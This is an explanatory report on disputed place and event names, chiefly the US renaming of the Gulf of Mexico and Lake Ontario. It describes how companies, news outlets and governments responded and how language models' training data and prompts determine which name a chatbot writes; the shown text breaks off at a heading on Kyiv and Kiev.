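# Disputed Place and Event Names in Chatbot Answers: The Gulf of America and Other Cases

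## What makes a name disputed, and how a chatbot comes to write one

Some places and events have rival names, meaning two or more names in current use that each belong to a side in a dispute. The gulf between Florida, Texas and Mexico became one of them in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the US government to replace "Gulf of Mexico" with "Gulf of America". Anyone who writes about such a place has to pick a name. Chatbots, which are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer questions in running text, usually do so without having been asked about the dispute.

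A good answer to the question "Which hurricanes have hit Louisiana in recent years?" would include Ida, which came ashore near Port Fourchon on 29 August 2021 with winds of 150 mph, and Francine, in September 2024. It might add that no named storm then struck the state until Tropical Storm Bertha in July 2026, a gap reported in local radio station KPEL's *Acadiana Could Get Through All of 2026 Without a Single Hurricane* (2026). The question isn't political, but these storms reach Louisiana over the water to its south, and an answer that describes a storm's path or explains why it strengthened so fast has to name that water.

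US government accounts of Hurricane Ida use different names for the Gulf. *Hurricane Ida* (Beven, Hagen and Berg, 2022), the National Hurricane Center's official report, describes the storm's centre leaving Cuba and emerging over the southeastern "Gulf of Mexico". The National Weather Service's *Hurricane Ida* page has the storm emerging over "the Southeastern Gulf", and the label on one track map reads "Gulf of America", a name the government adopted more than three years after the storm. The National Weather Service's page about Francine uses "Gulf of America" in a map label and "Gulf" in the caption below it. News organisations choose for themselves which name to use. NPR's *Isaias strengthens into the first hurricane of the Atlantic season*, an ordinary weather story from October 2026, uses "Gulf of Mexico".

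A writer can sometimes leave the name out. LSU's *Louisiana's Climate History*, a list of the state's disasters, gives dates, wind speeds and damage for Ida, Laura, Katrina and Rita without mentioning the gulf. A writer can also use just "Gulf" for readers who already know the area. But a list of dates doesn't answer a user who asks where a storm came from, and a reader in Europe or Asia may need to know which gulf is meant.

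Two terms help distinguish such cases from open arguments about naming. The default name is the name a model writes when the user has used neither rival name and has not asked about the dispute. Incidental use means a name appears in an answer about something else, such as weather or fishing.

### Four kinds of dispute

Names come into dispute for different reasons, and the reason affects how much a reader can infer from a writer's choice.

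"Kyiv" and "Kiev" both refer to the capital of Ukraine. "Kyiv" puts the Ukrainian form of the name into Latin letters, and "Kiev" the Russian form. Many English-language publishers have switched from "Kiev" to "Kyiv". A person who still types "Kiev" may hold a view about Ukraine, or may have learned the word from an old atlas.

The dispute over the names "Falklands" and "Malvinas" is about sovereignty. Britain governs the islands, Argentina claims them, and each name goes with one country's position. The connection is political, not legal. Völkerrechtsblog's *What's in a Name?* (2025), an analysis by the international-law researcher Denitza Petrounova, finds no basis in international law for linking a name directly to a territorial claim. Governments often act as if there were one. In Michigan Public's *Who will call it the Gulf of America?* (2025), an explainer on several naming disputes,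 Edmund Lin describes the rival names in the South China Sea as advancing a nationalist narrative and a historical claim. A reader may well take "Malvinas" as a statement about who ought to have the islands, even though using the name transfers no territory.

The Gulf is a shared water that no state owns. The United States, Mexico and Cuba all have coasts on it, and each has rights over the sea near its shore. It also contains pockets of high seas, as the deep-sea ecologist Andrew Thaler told TRT World in January 2025. No government can therefore claim the whole of it as a domestic feature to name as it likes. (Lake Ontario, which a US order renamed in 2026, is also a shared water, but there the border with Canada runs through the lake and leaves no part unowned.)

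Petrounova points out that the Gulf case involves no maritime border dispute, unlike the South China Sea case. In 2012 the Philippines gave the name "West Philippine Sea" to the zone it claims there, and China objects because it claims the area too. That name covers only part of the South China Sea, so a writer who swaps one name for the other changes the area under discussion as well as which side the wording favors.

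Events have rival names too. When Russia sent its army into Ukraine in February 2022, the Russian government announced a "special military operation"; Ukraine and most Western governments call it an invasion. Unlike "Falklands" and "Malvinas", these names also describe what happened, so one can be more accurate than the other.

### Exonyms and endonyms

Many places have several names for reasons that aren't political. An endonym is the name people use locally, such as Firenze. An exonym is the place's name in another language, such as Florence. Jaillard (2021), in a French paper for the United Nations' group of experts on geographical names, traced how some exonyms arose. Latin *Londinium* became "London" in English and "Londres" in French as each language changed. Other exonyms are translations, such as "Deux-Ponts", the French name for the German town of Zweibrücken. Both names mean "two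 bridges".

Bodies of water can also have more than one name without a dispute. The English Channel is La Manche in French, and Petrounova gives the pair as a well-known example of two names in accepted use. The German, Danish and Swedish names for the Baltic mean "East Sea", while the Estonian name means "West Sea", because Estonia lies on the opposite shore. Americans write Rio Grande and Mexicans Río Bravo for the river on their border, and in 1944 the two governments put both names into a treaty about its water. South Korea wants the world to use "East Sea" for the Sea of Japan, and Japan has resisted this since the early 1990s. The name is as plain as the Baltic ones, but it is disputed because two governments are arguing over it.

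The distinction between a translation and a competing name matters when comparing a chatbot's answers across languages. "Golfo de México" is the Spanish form of "Gulf of Mexico", so the difference needs no political explanation, whereas "Gulf of America" is a competing name in English. Some names are hard to classify. "Islas Malvinas" is both the ordinary Spanish name of the islands and the name in Argentina's claim, so its use in a Spanish answer may or may not be politically significant.

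Specialists disagree about where to draw the line between endonyms and exonyms. According to *The Crucial and Contested Concept of the Endonym/Exonym Divide*, linguists of one school treat the two as ends of a continuum, while cultural geographers look only at where the people who use the name live in relation to the place. If location alone decides, the people on each shore of a gulf could have their own endonym for it, and the advice to "use the local name" would not settle which one to write.

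### Who has authority over a name

Many countries have a national names board. The American one works under a 1947 law, in the U.S. Code chapter *Board on Geographic Names*, that makes the Secretary of the Interior and the board responsible for providing uniform names "throughout the Federal Government". The board's part-time members come from six departments, including Defense and State, and from four other bodies, including the CIA and the Postal Service. They approve or reject names proposed by others instead of inventing their own, and anyone may propose a name for a place inside the United States. The Geographic Names Information System (GNIS), the government's database, lists the official names of domestic places.

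Decisions of the U.S. Board on Geographic Names "are not binding outside the Federal Government", according to *Getting the Facts Straight*, a 2016 fact sheet in which the board corrected the belief that they apply to everyone in the country. The U.S. Geological Survey, whose staff support the board's domestic work, says the same in *Is the federal government responsible for updating geographic names* and directs questions about the names on a company's map to the company.

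The United Nations Group of Experts on Geographical Names dates from 1959. According to *United Nations and geographical names*, a British government guidance document, the UN set it up because inconsistent spellings were causing it problems. The group's work is mostly technical, but a UN conference in 1977 also considered features that several countries share. It recommended that if those countries cannot agree on one name, everyone should accept the names that each of them uses. Völkerrechtsblog classes this resolution as soft law, meaning it is not binding. Japan reads it as covering only land under shared sovereignty, while South Korea also applies it to seas, including the one between the two countries.

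The nearest thing to an authority on the names of seas is the International Hydrographic Organization, an intergovernmental body with about a hundred member states that sets standards for nautical charts. Its 1972 resolution gives chart makers much the same advice on shared waters as the UN's. Its *Limits of Oceans and Seas* (1953) lists the world's seas with their boundaries, and entry 26 is "Gulf of Mexico". The list is weak support for an official ruling, however, because the organisation drew the limits for the convenience of national chart offices, and the preface states that they "have no political significance whatsoever". The 1953 edition is also still the current one, because member states could not agree on a revision.

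The organisation responded to that deadlock by deciding to stop using names. Its new dataset will identify each sea area only by a number (Palmer, 2025, *Report of the International Hydrographic Organization*). Navigation software can use these numbers, but they are of little use to a person who asks about hurricanes, so the plan doesn't resolve which names to use in ordinary prose.

None of these bodies can require ordinary speakers to use a name. The Independent's *The White House says it's a 'fact' that the Gulf of Mexico* (2025) explained that a US president can change the name for official American purposes but cannot dictate what the rest of the world calls the Gulf. Newspapers, map companies, teachers and private citizens decide for themselves, and AI companies have no duty to follow these bodies either. The bodies do have indirect influence, because government websites and charts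 repeat the official name and other people copy it. "Names work because they are shared," the geographer Gerry Kearns wrote in an essay that TRT World quoted. On that view, a name gets its standing from use, which now includes chatbot answers.

### How a language model arrives at a name

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

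Suppose the text so far ends with "Ida strengthened over the Gulf of", and the model gives "Mexico" a probability of 0.90 and "America" 0.08 (these figures are invented). If the program picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, about nine answers in ten will contain the older name, and two people who ask the same question on the same day can get different names. If the model had written "Ida strengthened over the Gulf and", the choice would not have arisen. The user's question is part of the text so far, so its wording also affects the probabilities. A name can enter an answer at five other points.

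Pretraining comes first. The developer runs the model on an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. If most weather reports in that text use "Gulf of Mexico", the model becomes likely to write that name when it describes the weather.

The training cutoff is the date after which the training text contains little or nothing, so a model can hardly learn a later name through pretraining. A model's knowledge can become less reliable even before that date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a September 2026 page comparing the developer's Claude models, gives each a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model still on offer then, this date is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says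 that the model's training data ends in July 2025. GNIS had switched to "Gulf of America" by 10 February 2025, so the new name falls in the period for which the model's knowledge is weakest. The newer models in Anthropic's *Models overview*, from October 2026, have cutoffs in June 2026, so their training data can include well over a year of text in which both names occur.

The developer then post-trains the model on sample answers, ratings of its answers and written rules, which turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. A name can enter the model's answers directly, through a sample answer or rule that contains it, or indirectly, for instance if raters prefer official names or prefer to see both names.

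A system prompt consists of standing instructions that a developer or business places before the user's message. Anthropic uses one in its own apps to supply current information, such as the date, and to encourage certain behaviour, according to its *System prompts*. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes news from after the model's cutoff, namely that the company suspended access to two other models in June 2026 and restored it in July. A similar sentence could supply a new place name. Anthropic does not apply these prompts when other businesses use its models through its programming interface, so the same model may write one name in Anthropic's app and another in a travel company's app.

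Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents and adding their text, including any place names, to the text the model continues when it answers. Anthropic offers web search as a tool for its models, though a customer's administrator can switch it off. For the question about Louisiana, a search might return the hurricane center's report on Ida, which uses "Gulf of Mexico" throughout its account of the storm, or the weather service's page, which has "Gulf of America" on the map.

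## The orders renaming the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario, and who followed them

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14172 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch of the US government. This one, in the Federal Register's *Restoring Names That Honor American Greatness* (2025), sets tasks for the Secretary of the Interior, the Board on Geographic Names and the federal agencies. The Secretary had 30 days to rename the Gulf and then had to update GNIS. The board had to issue guidance so that federal maps, contracts and other documents would use the new name. The order contains no instruction to anyone outside the federal government. (Rules for chatbots that the government itself buys are a separate matter.)

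The order doesn't make clear which water Trump renamed. In one paragraph, he directs that the whole of "the area formerly known as the Gulf of Mexico" officially become the Gulf of America. The next paragraph, which sets the Secretary's task, covers only the US continental shelf, from the coasts of Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and Florida out to the boundary with Mexico and Cuba. Under this narrower wording, the water off Veracruz is still the Gulf of Mexico.

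Interior Secretary Doug Burgum dropped the limit in his order of 7 February 2025, *The Gulf of America* (Interior Department, 2025). He told the board to rename "the feature currently known as the Gulf of Mexico" and did not mention the shelf. GNIS follows Burgum's version. A copy of its entry on the map site MyTopo describes a gulf with southern and southwestern shores in Mexico. On 11 February the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA, 2025) made the same change in the government's database of foreign place names.

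Volunteers who edit OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, compared the federal records in a forum thread called *Gulf of America*. They found no federal map that treats the shelf as a separate feature. They also found that GNIS still lists "Gulf of Mexico" as a variant name, although Trump had ordered all references to it removed.

President Claudia Sheinbaum of Mexico maintains that Trump's order renamed only the part of the Gulf over the US shelf, and that US legal authority to rename anything ends 12 nautical miles from the coast. She has a point about the wording of the order, but Burgum and the federal databases went beyond it. A spokesperson for the International Hydrographic Organization told WGCU that there is no formal agreement on naming maritime zones (*Along Gulf Coast, Trump's plan for 'Gulf of America' touches residents' pride*, 2025).

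### Denali and Mount McKinley

In the same order, Trump restored the name "Mount McKinley" to North America's highest mountain. The federal government had used that name from 1917 until 2015, when it adopted "Denali", which means "the high one" in the Koyukon language. Alaska had asked for "Denali" in 1975, and the federal government took 40 years to agree, according to *When Will Trump Try to Change "New Mexico" to "New America?"* (2026), from the law blog Dorf on Law. Trump gave his Interior Secretary 30 days to change the name back.

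The mountain is entirely in Alaska, so no other country has a competing official name for it. "The official name is Mount McKinley" is therefore true, while the same sentence about the Gulf of America is accurate only with "US" before "name". Germany's committee on geographical names made this distinction when it advised publishers to write "Mount McKinley (Denali)" for the mountain and keep "Golf von Mexiko" for the Gulf.

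The authority to rename the mountain was clear, but the name "Mount McKinley" was unpopular in Alaska. Alaska Survey Research polled 1,816 adults in the state in January 2025 and found 54% against it and 26% for it. Trump did not rename the surrounding park, which is still called Denali National Park and Preserve.

### How the Gulf's new name reached online maps

The Board on Geographic Names received a proposal for the name "Gulf of America" in 2006 and unanimously turned it down. In 2025 the president and the Interior Secretary ordered the renaming, and the board carried it out.

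Google announced on 27 January that it would follow GNIS. According to its 10 February notice, *Gulf of America name change in the U.S.* (2025), people in the United States see "Gulf of America", people in Mexico see "Gulf of Mexico", and everyone else sees "Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America)". On a phone, Google works out the country from the SIM card, the network and the regional settings. On the web, it uses the region a person has selected in the search settings, or the device's location if there is none. Michigan Public reported that Google called this longstanding practice for places whose official names differ between countries.

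Under this rule, the label depends on where the reader is, so someone in Texas who scrolls south to the coast of Campeche still sees "Gulf of America". A chatbot could apply the same rule only if it knew the user's country, and the name would stay the same if the user forwarded the answer to someone in Mexico.

Apple and Microsoft changed their maps on 11 February, according to *Apple, Google and Microsoft now show 'Gulf of America' on online maps* (Brisbin, 2025), a report for a Texas radio programme. Apple gave no reasons. The technology blog Daring Fireball noted in *Golfo del Gringo Loco* (2025) that this silence has an advantage, because a company that never declares a policy can change its labels later without withdrawing one. MapQuest refused to make the change and joked that it had lost the ability to update its maps when AOL owned it in the 2000s.

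Federal officials kept track of which companies had switched to the new name. Emails in *Inside the Frantic Push to Change Online Maps* (Levinthal, 2025) show that the acting head of the US Geological Survey woke on 10 February to an urgent request from the Interior Department for a list, due by the end of the day, of federal "and private sector maps" that had switched. The emails show that the administration wanted the name on private maps too, but they don't prove that pressure changed any label. Google had announced its decision before the request.

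Some firms missed the change. Trump Mobile, a phone company the Trump Organization launched in June 2025, published a coverage map with the label "Gulf of Mexico," presumably by oversight. It took the map down the same day after people noticed.

Sheinbaum threatened to sue Google in February 2025, and by 9 May the Mexican government had sued over the label that users in the United States see. Her case relies on the narrower reading of the order, arguing that the United States cannot rename the whole Gulf even if it can rename waters near its own coast. Google has kept its rule despite the suit. In August 2026 it described the rule as its long-standing policy and applied it to another body of water.

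### Congress, the public and the press

Congress has not written the new name into law. The House of Representatives passed the Gulf of America Act, which would do so, by 211 votes to 206 on 8 May 2025, but the Senate has not acted on it. Federal statutes still use "Gulf of Mexico", including in the definitions in the submerged lands law (43 U.S.C. 1301). The US government therefore officially uses both names, the new one in agency documents and the old one in its laws.

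Polls found that most Americans opposed the change. In mid-January 2025, days before the order, a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,650 registered voters found 72% against renaming the Gulf and 28% in favour. A national Marquette University poll of 1,018 people in February found 71% against and 29% in favour. Florida was a little more divided, with 58% against the new name and 31% for it in a University of North Florida poll of 871 registered voters. The state's governor, Ron DeSantis, had used "Gulf of America" in an order about winter weather in the week of Trump's inauguration, according to WGCU. These polls measured approval of the renaming, not which name people use.

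News stories are better evidence of use. In October 2025 Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, found that "Gulf of Mexico" generally appeared more often in the news than "Gulf of America" and that the gap was mostly growing. He extended the count in September 2026, and his figures are in a Mexican newspaper column, SDP Noticias' *Golfo de México golea a Gulf of America* (2026). Benton used a news database to count stories from 1 February 2025 to 26 August 2026 in three groups of US outlets, which can overlap. The table shows the number of stories containing "Gulf of Mexico" for each story containing "Gulf of America".

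| Outlets | February 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 247 large national outlets | 1.24 | 7.23 |
| 572 outlets that Democrats prefer | 2.51 | 26.89 |
| 406 outlets that Republicans prefer | 0.58 | 3.13 |

The last row is the most surprising. In February 2025 the outlets that Republicans prefer used "Gulf of America" more often than the older name, but by August 2026 they used it only about a quarter of the time. Part of the drop may come from a change in what the stories were about. The renaming was news in February 2025, and reports on it had to mention the new name. By August 2026 more of the stories were presumably about storms, oil and fishing, where the name is incidental. If so, the later figures are a better guide to which name American journalists use when the dispute isn't the topic.

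The same column reports a count of 110 outlets to 0 in favour of "Gulf of Mexico" in the rest of the world. The columnist got this count by asking an AI system to check two outlets in each of 55 countries and economies, so it deserves less trust than Benton's figures. Academic usage points the same way, as a hand check of 150 Google Scholar results in August 2025 found the new name almost only in work with US affiliations.

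Companies with business in the Gulf used different names for it. Bloomberg Government's *America or Mexico?* (2025) found that, in reports to investors, Chevron had adopted "Gulf of America" while ConocoPhillips had kept "Gulf of Mexico". In Alabama, a new law limits which name some newsrooms can use. BirminghamWatch's *WBHM, other outlets deal with pointless law on Gulf name* (2026) predicted that local reporters would get around it by saying "the Gulf".

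### The Associated Press

The Associated Press (AP) is a news agency whose stories appear in newspapers around the world and whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow. On 23 January 2025 it announced that it would keep writing "Gulf of Mexico" while acknowledging the name Trump had chosen. In an explanation printed by Nieman Lab, AP said that as a global agency it wants place names to be "easily recognizable to all audiences", and that it reviews its guidance partly to keep up with common usage. It also cited the Gulf of California, which Mexico calls the Sea of Cortez and for which AP sometimes uses both names.

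In the same announcement, AP accepted "Mount McKinley" from Trump's order because the mountain is in the United States and the federal government has clear authority over its name. AP used the same test when it decided not to adopt the order's name for the Gulf.

Other newsrooms chose differently. Bloomberg followed AP, Fox News and Axios adopted "Gulf of America", and USA Today used both names.

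On 11 February the White House barred an AP reporter from an Oval Office event. According to Poynter, press secretary Karoline Leavitt defended the name as a fact the next day, citing the Interior Department's designation and the map changes at Apple and Google. These are weak grounds because two of her three authorities lead back to Trump. The Interior Department had acted on his order, and Google had acted on the department's database.

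The White House soon barred AP's journalists from the Oval Office and Air Force One indefinitely, and deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich accused the agency of "misinformation". Trump confirmed that the ban would last until AP gave in. Other outlets had also kept the older name, and Columbia Journalism Review at first found it hard to see why Trump had singled out AP.

AP sued Budowich, Leavitt and chief of staff Susie Wiles on 21 February 2025. It argued that officials were punishing it for its choice of words, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the press. The case, *Associated Press v. Budowich*, has gone back and forth:

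- On 8 April 2025 Judge Trevor McFadden ordered the White House to lift the restrictions while the case continued.
- On 6 June a federal appeals court in Washington suspended most of that order by two votes to one. The majority thought AP unlikely to win, because a president may choose which journalists to admit to spaces such as the Oval Office and Air Force One. It left the order in force for the East Room, a larger room for public events.
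- On 22 July the full appeals court refused AP's request to reconsider. The appeal itself is still pending.

The case is about access to the president. None of these rulings obliges AP to write "Gulf of America" or settles the Gulf's name. NOTUS's *What Trump's 'Gulf of America' Tells Us About 'Lake America'*, an explainer from August 2026, cites McFadden's order as a sign that the government cannot force a name on Americans. That is fair but incomplete, because the June decision took away most of the order's practical effect, and a news agency that keeps its own wording can still lose access to the president.

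### Lake Ontario

Trump signed a similar order about Lake Ontario on 27 August 2026, after trade talks with Canada had stalled. Executive Order 14422, the Federal Register's *Honoring the American History of the Great Lakes and Renaming Lake Ontario* (2026), makes "Lake America" the name for federal use. It has no equivalent of the Gulf order's continental shelf wording. Trump defined the lake by its shores, with New York to the south and east and the Canadian province of Ontario to the north, west and southwest, so the new name covers the Canadian side too.

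Trump argued that the deepest parts of Lake Ontario lie in US territory and that the United States has spent far more than Canada on protecting the Great Lakes. He did not mention a 1989 agreement that requires the Board on Geographic Names to coordinate the names of shared features with its Canadian counterpart. The United States has no such agreement with Mexico or Cuba, so on this point the lake order is harder to defend than the Gulf order.

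GNIS changed within days, and Google followed it. Axios' *Google Maps switches to "Lake America"* (2026) reports that users in the United States see "Lake America", users in Canada see "Lake Ontario", and users elsewhere see "Lake Ontario (Lake America)". For maps on other companies' websites, the site's developer selects the region, so a Canadian reader can count on seeing "Lake Ontario" only if the developer has set the region to Canada.

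Apple kept "Lake Ontario" for a short time after Google changed the name, then switched as well on about 1 September, according to Axios' *Apple joins Google in renaming Lake Ontario to "Lake America"* (2026). The Western Journal's *Associated Press Digs In, Will Not Recognize Trump Order on 'Lake America'* (2026) cites AP for Burgum's explanation that Trump had "reached out to Apple directly". Apple had also changed the Gulf's name without explanation, so it's hard to tell how much the president's request mattered.

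Trump then announced in a post that the name change was "complete, ratified, and binding". *Trump Follows Up on 'Lake Ontario' Name Change* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, reproduced the post. The change was neither ratified nor binding, because Apple and Google have no power to ratify a place name and nobody is obliged to use their labels.

MapQuest again refused to adopt the new name. AP kept "Lake Ontario" and will mention Trump's name for the lake where it is relevant. Gizmodo (2026) reported that Wikipedia's editors argued over their article on the lake. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's reply, which appears in The Map Room's *MapQuest's Moment*, mostly covered the name's history. "Ontario" comes from a word in the language of the Wendat, an Indigenous people, that means the lake is beautiful and big. Carney wrote that the name is more than 400 years old and that Canadians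 would call the lake Lake Ontario "then, now and always".

On the day of the lake order, Trump also floated new names for the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Raw Story's *'It gets dumber'* (2026). He returned to the subject in Clarksville in October, and by his account Google had declined to rename an ocean. The title of The Stochastic Parrot's *One Ocean, Filed as a Joke by One Desk and a Plan* (2026), a machine-written survey of the coverage, suggests that newsrooms disagreed about how seriously to take him.

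The story about Google comes from Trump, so a chatbot should not state as fact that Google refused. A refusal would fit Google's 2008 statement that it preferred names in widespread daily use to "any arbitrary governmental re-naming", with the Pacific Ocean as its example. But under the rule Google announced in 2025, a change in GNIS would normally change the label for users in the United States.

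### Which sentences can be wrong

A chatbot can get facts about these names wrong, but some sentences differ only in which name the writer chose.

| Sentence | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "US federal agencies call the Gulf the Gulf of America." | True | Trump and Burgum ordered it, and GNIS has the name. |
| "Google Maps shows Lake America to users in the United States." | True | Google follows GNIS there. |
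| "Congress renamed the Gulf of Mexico." | False | Only the House passed the bill. |
| "Trump's order requires Americans to write Lake America." | False | The order binds federal agencies. |
| "AP refuses to mention the name Gulf of America." | False | AP acknowledges it beside the older name. |
| "Canada has accepted the name Lake America." | False | Carney rejected it. |
| "Ida crossed the Gulf of Mexico." / "Ida crossed the Gulf of America." | Choice | Both names identify the same water. |
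| "Toronto is on Lake Ontario." / "Toronto is on Lake America." | Choice | Both names identify the same lake. |

A model whose training data ends in 2024 may deny that any government uses "Gulf of America", and one whose training data covers the Gulf's renaming may still describe "Lake America" as a joke. Models can also err in the opposite direction by calling "Gulf of Mexico" the former name without saying whose, since Mexico, the federal statutes and most American news stories still use it.

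"The Gulf's official name is the Gulf of America" needs the qualifier "in US federal use", because the name is official for US federal agencies but not for Mexico. No similar qualifier applies to the two sentences about Ida. Both describe the storm crossing the same water, so either one correctly tells a user where it came from.

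## How training text sets the default name

If neither the user nor the developer has hinted at which name to use, a model's choice depends mostly on how often each name appeared in similar passages of its training text. Accuracy can't explain the choice, because "Ida crossed the Gulf of Mexico" and "Ida crossed the Gulf of America" are both accurate.

### From counts to probabilities

Before it adds a token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

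p(token) = exp(score of that token) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The exponential function makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two rival tokens, such as "Mexico" and "America" after "Gulf of", the sum cancels out and only the difference between their scores matters:

ln [p(America) ÷ p(Mexico)] = score(America) − score(Mexico)

The left side is the log-odds of the new name. When it is zero, the two names are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the new name by about 2.7. If the program splits a name into several tokens, it calculates a probability for each token, and the name's probability is the product of these.

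Pretraining sets the scores. At each token of the training text, the developer's software computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model to make the penalty smaller. Suppose that in passages of a certain kind "America" follows "Gulf of" in a share s of cases and "Mexico" follows in the rest. If the model gives "America" the probability p and "Mexico" the remainder, its average penalty is

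−s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals s. Training therefore pushes the model towards the share in its text. Neither the age of a name nor its official status enters the calculation.

Real models follow this pattern fairly closely. Pythia-12B, an open model whose training text is public, completes word sequences more easily the more often they occur in that text, according to *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024). Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded the probabilities of "was", "is", "will" and similar verbs. For two OLMo 2 models, they also counted how often years and verb tenses occur together in the training data, and the counts closely matched the models' probabilities. When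 the second stage of pretraining introduced a different mix of text, the year at which the models switched from past to present or future tense moved two years later. The year implied by the counts also moved later, by four or six years depending on the counting method.

When texts disagree about a place's name, pretraining won't eliminate either version, if small models trained on arithmetic are any guide. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. When the errors all followed one false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%, about equal to its 50% share of the training solutions. A different false rule did somewhat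 worse than its frequency, so consistency doesn't always protect an error. Rival place names resemble the consistent rule because each one recurs in the same form across many documents.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the training text contains one million mentions of the Gulf from before the renaming, all of them "Gulf of Mexico", and 100,000 from after it, of which 20% are "Gulf of America". The new name then accounts for 20,000 of the 1.1 million mentions, or 1.8%. If a model's probabilities matched these shares, a program that picked tokens at random according to those probabilities would write the new name about once in 55 times. A program that always picked the most likely token would never write it.

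But 1.8% is an average over all kinds of text, and a model's probabilities depend on the text so far. Suppose that text is the opening of a US government notice from late 2025 about offshore drilling leases, and that 95% of such notices in the training text use the new name. The log-odds are then ln(95 ÷ 5), or about +2.9, so the context has raised them by nearly seven points and reversed the default. For the two names to be equally likely, a context has to be 54 times as common around the new name as around the old one. The lease notice easily exceeds that ratio, but a recent date alone doesn't reach it, since only 20% of the newer mentions use the new name.

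Post-training can also shift the default. To make the two names equally likely in ordinary text, it would have to raise the new name's score by four points relative to the old one, which multiplies its odds by 54. The table shows the effect if the same shift applied everywhere.

| Text so far | Share of new name | Log-odds | Share after a shift of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text of unknown date | 1.8% | −4.0 | 50% |
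| Ordinary text from after the change | 20% | −1.4 | 93% |
| Federal lease notice from late 2025 | 95% | +2.9 | 99.9% |

A uniform shift large enough to split ordinary answers evenly between the two names would therefore put "Gulf of America" in nearly every passage with a recent date, even though most writers of such passages in the example use the older name. To split both kinds of text evenly, a developer would have to train a different shift for each.

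Context can reverse defaults in real models. *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* (2023) tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on pairs of words with American and British spellings. After an American spelling, the model gave the British form of the next word a probability of 0.13, and after a British spelling it gave 0.64. The corresponding shares in the training text were 0.05 and 0.66, so the model had learned a slightly weaker version of the pattern. The same tendency probably keeps names consistent within an answer, since using "Gulf of America" in the first paragraph makes it more likely in the second.

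A date in the prompt can also affect a model's answer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. The researchers blocked the flow of information from the year in the prompt to other positions and measured how much the predictions worsened. In the early and middle layers, the year affected how the model processed the subject of the question. From the middle layers onward, it affected the last position, where the model produces the answer. The study tested facts rather than place names, but a date at the top of a document could influence the model's choice of place name in the same ways.

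### A default traced from corpus to answer

In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) traced the American English default from training text to answers. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, some differing in spelling and others using different words for the same thing. American forms were more common than British ones in all six pretraining collections they checked. Among spellings, the American share ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. American English was also more common in all 21 public post-training datasets, with 76% of 28.9 million occurrences.

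Nayeem and Rafiei then gave ten models pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form. All ten assigned the British sentence a lower probability, even when both sentences had the same number of tokens. The models were five base models (the versions before post-training) and their post-trained counterparts, and the gap was larger after post-training in all five cases. This doesn't prove that post-training caused the increase, as Nayeem and Rafiei note, but an increase makes sense given what the datasets contain.

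In the last step, ten models answered questions in "English", with no region specified. Depending on the model, 66% to 79% of the answers leaned American. When the prompt asked for British English, the American-leaning share of GPT-4o's answers to encyclopedic questions fell from 79% to 45%, while the share for StableLM-2, a small model from a British company, fell only from 74% to 70%.

The shares in the training data (76%) and the answers (roughly 74%) are close partly by coincidence, since the first is based on word counts and the second on classifying whole answers. The classification method also leaves out phrases with place names, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, "color" and "colour" are a good parallel for "Kiev" and "Kyiv". In the spelling case, the more common form in the text became the default at every stage, and there is no evidence that a developer chose it.

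### Why old names last

In the worked example, if writers keep using "Gulf of America" 20% of the time, adding more recent text can raise the name's share in ordinary text towards 20% but not above it. The real limit may be lower, since the older name was pulling ahead in the news counts by August 2026.

Old text also makes up more of the training data than a cutoff date implies. *Dated Data* (2024) found large differences between the cutoffs that developers report and the dates up to which models actually reflect a resource such as Wikipedia. One reason is that new web crawls collect many old pages. Another is that developers' software for removing duplicates misses some near-copies, so older versions of a page stay in the data. In medicine, *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found that earlier research reviews were more prevalent than later ones in an open model's training text, and suggested that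 older findings had had more time to spread across news stories and follow-up studies. A name that writers have used for centuries has the same advantage over one from 2025.

A developer can continue pretraining on newer text, but the results are uneven. According to *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), the best predictor of whether a model learns new information about a place or other entity is how often the original pretraining text mentioned it. Models learned updates about frequently mentioned entities but later partly lost them. For rare entities, the gains were small and brief, and models never learned some of the updates. The Gulf is one of the most written-about seas in English, so models should learn its new name more readily than a renamed creek's.

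The choice of training examples can also make a new answer the default without erasing the old one. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), researchers continued training a Google model on facts that change, such as who coaches a football club. The model learned the recent answers from questions that didn't mention a year, and kept its knowledge of the past through questions that specified a year from 2001 to 2023. A developer could do the same with place and event names by using the new name in undated examples and the old name in historical ones.

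### Kyiv and Kiev

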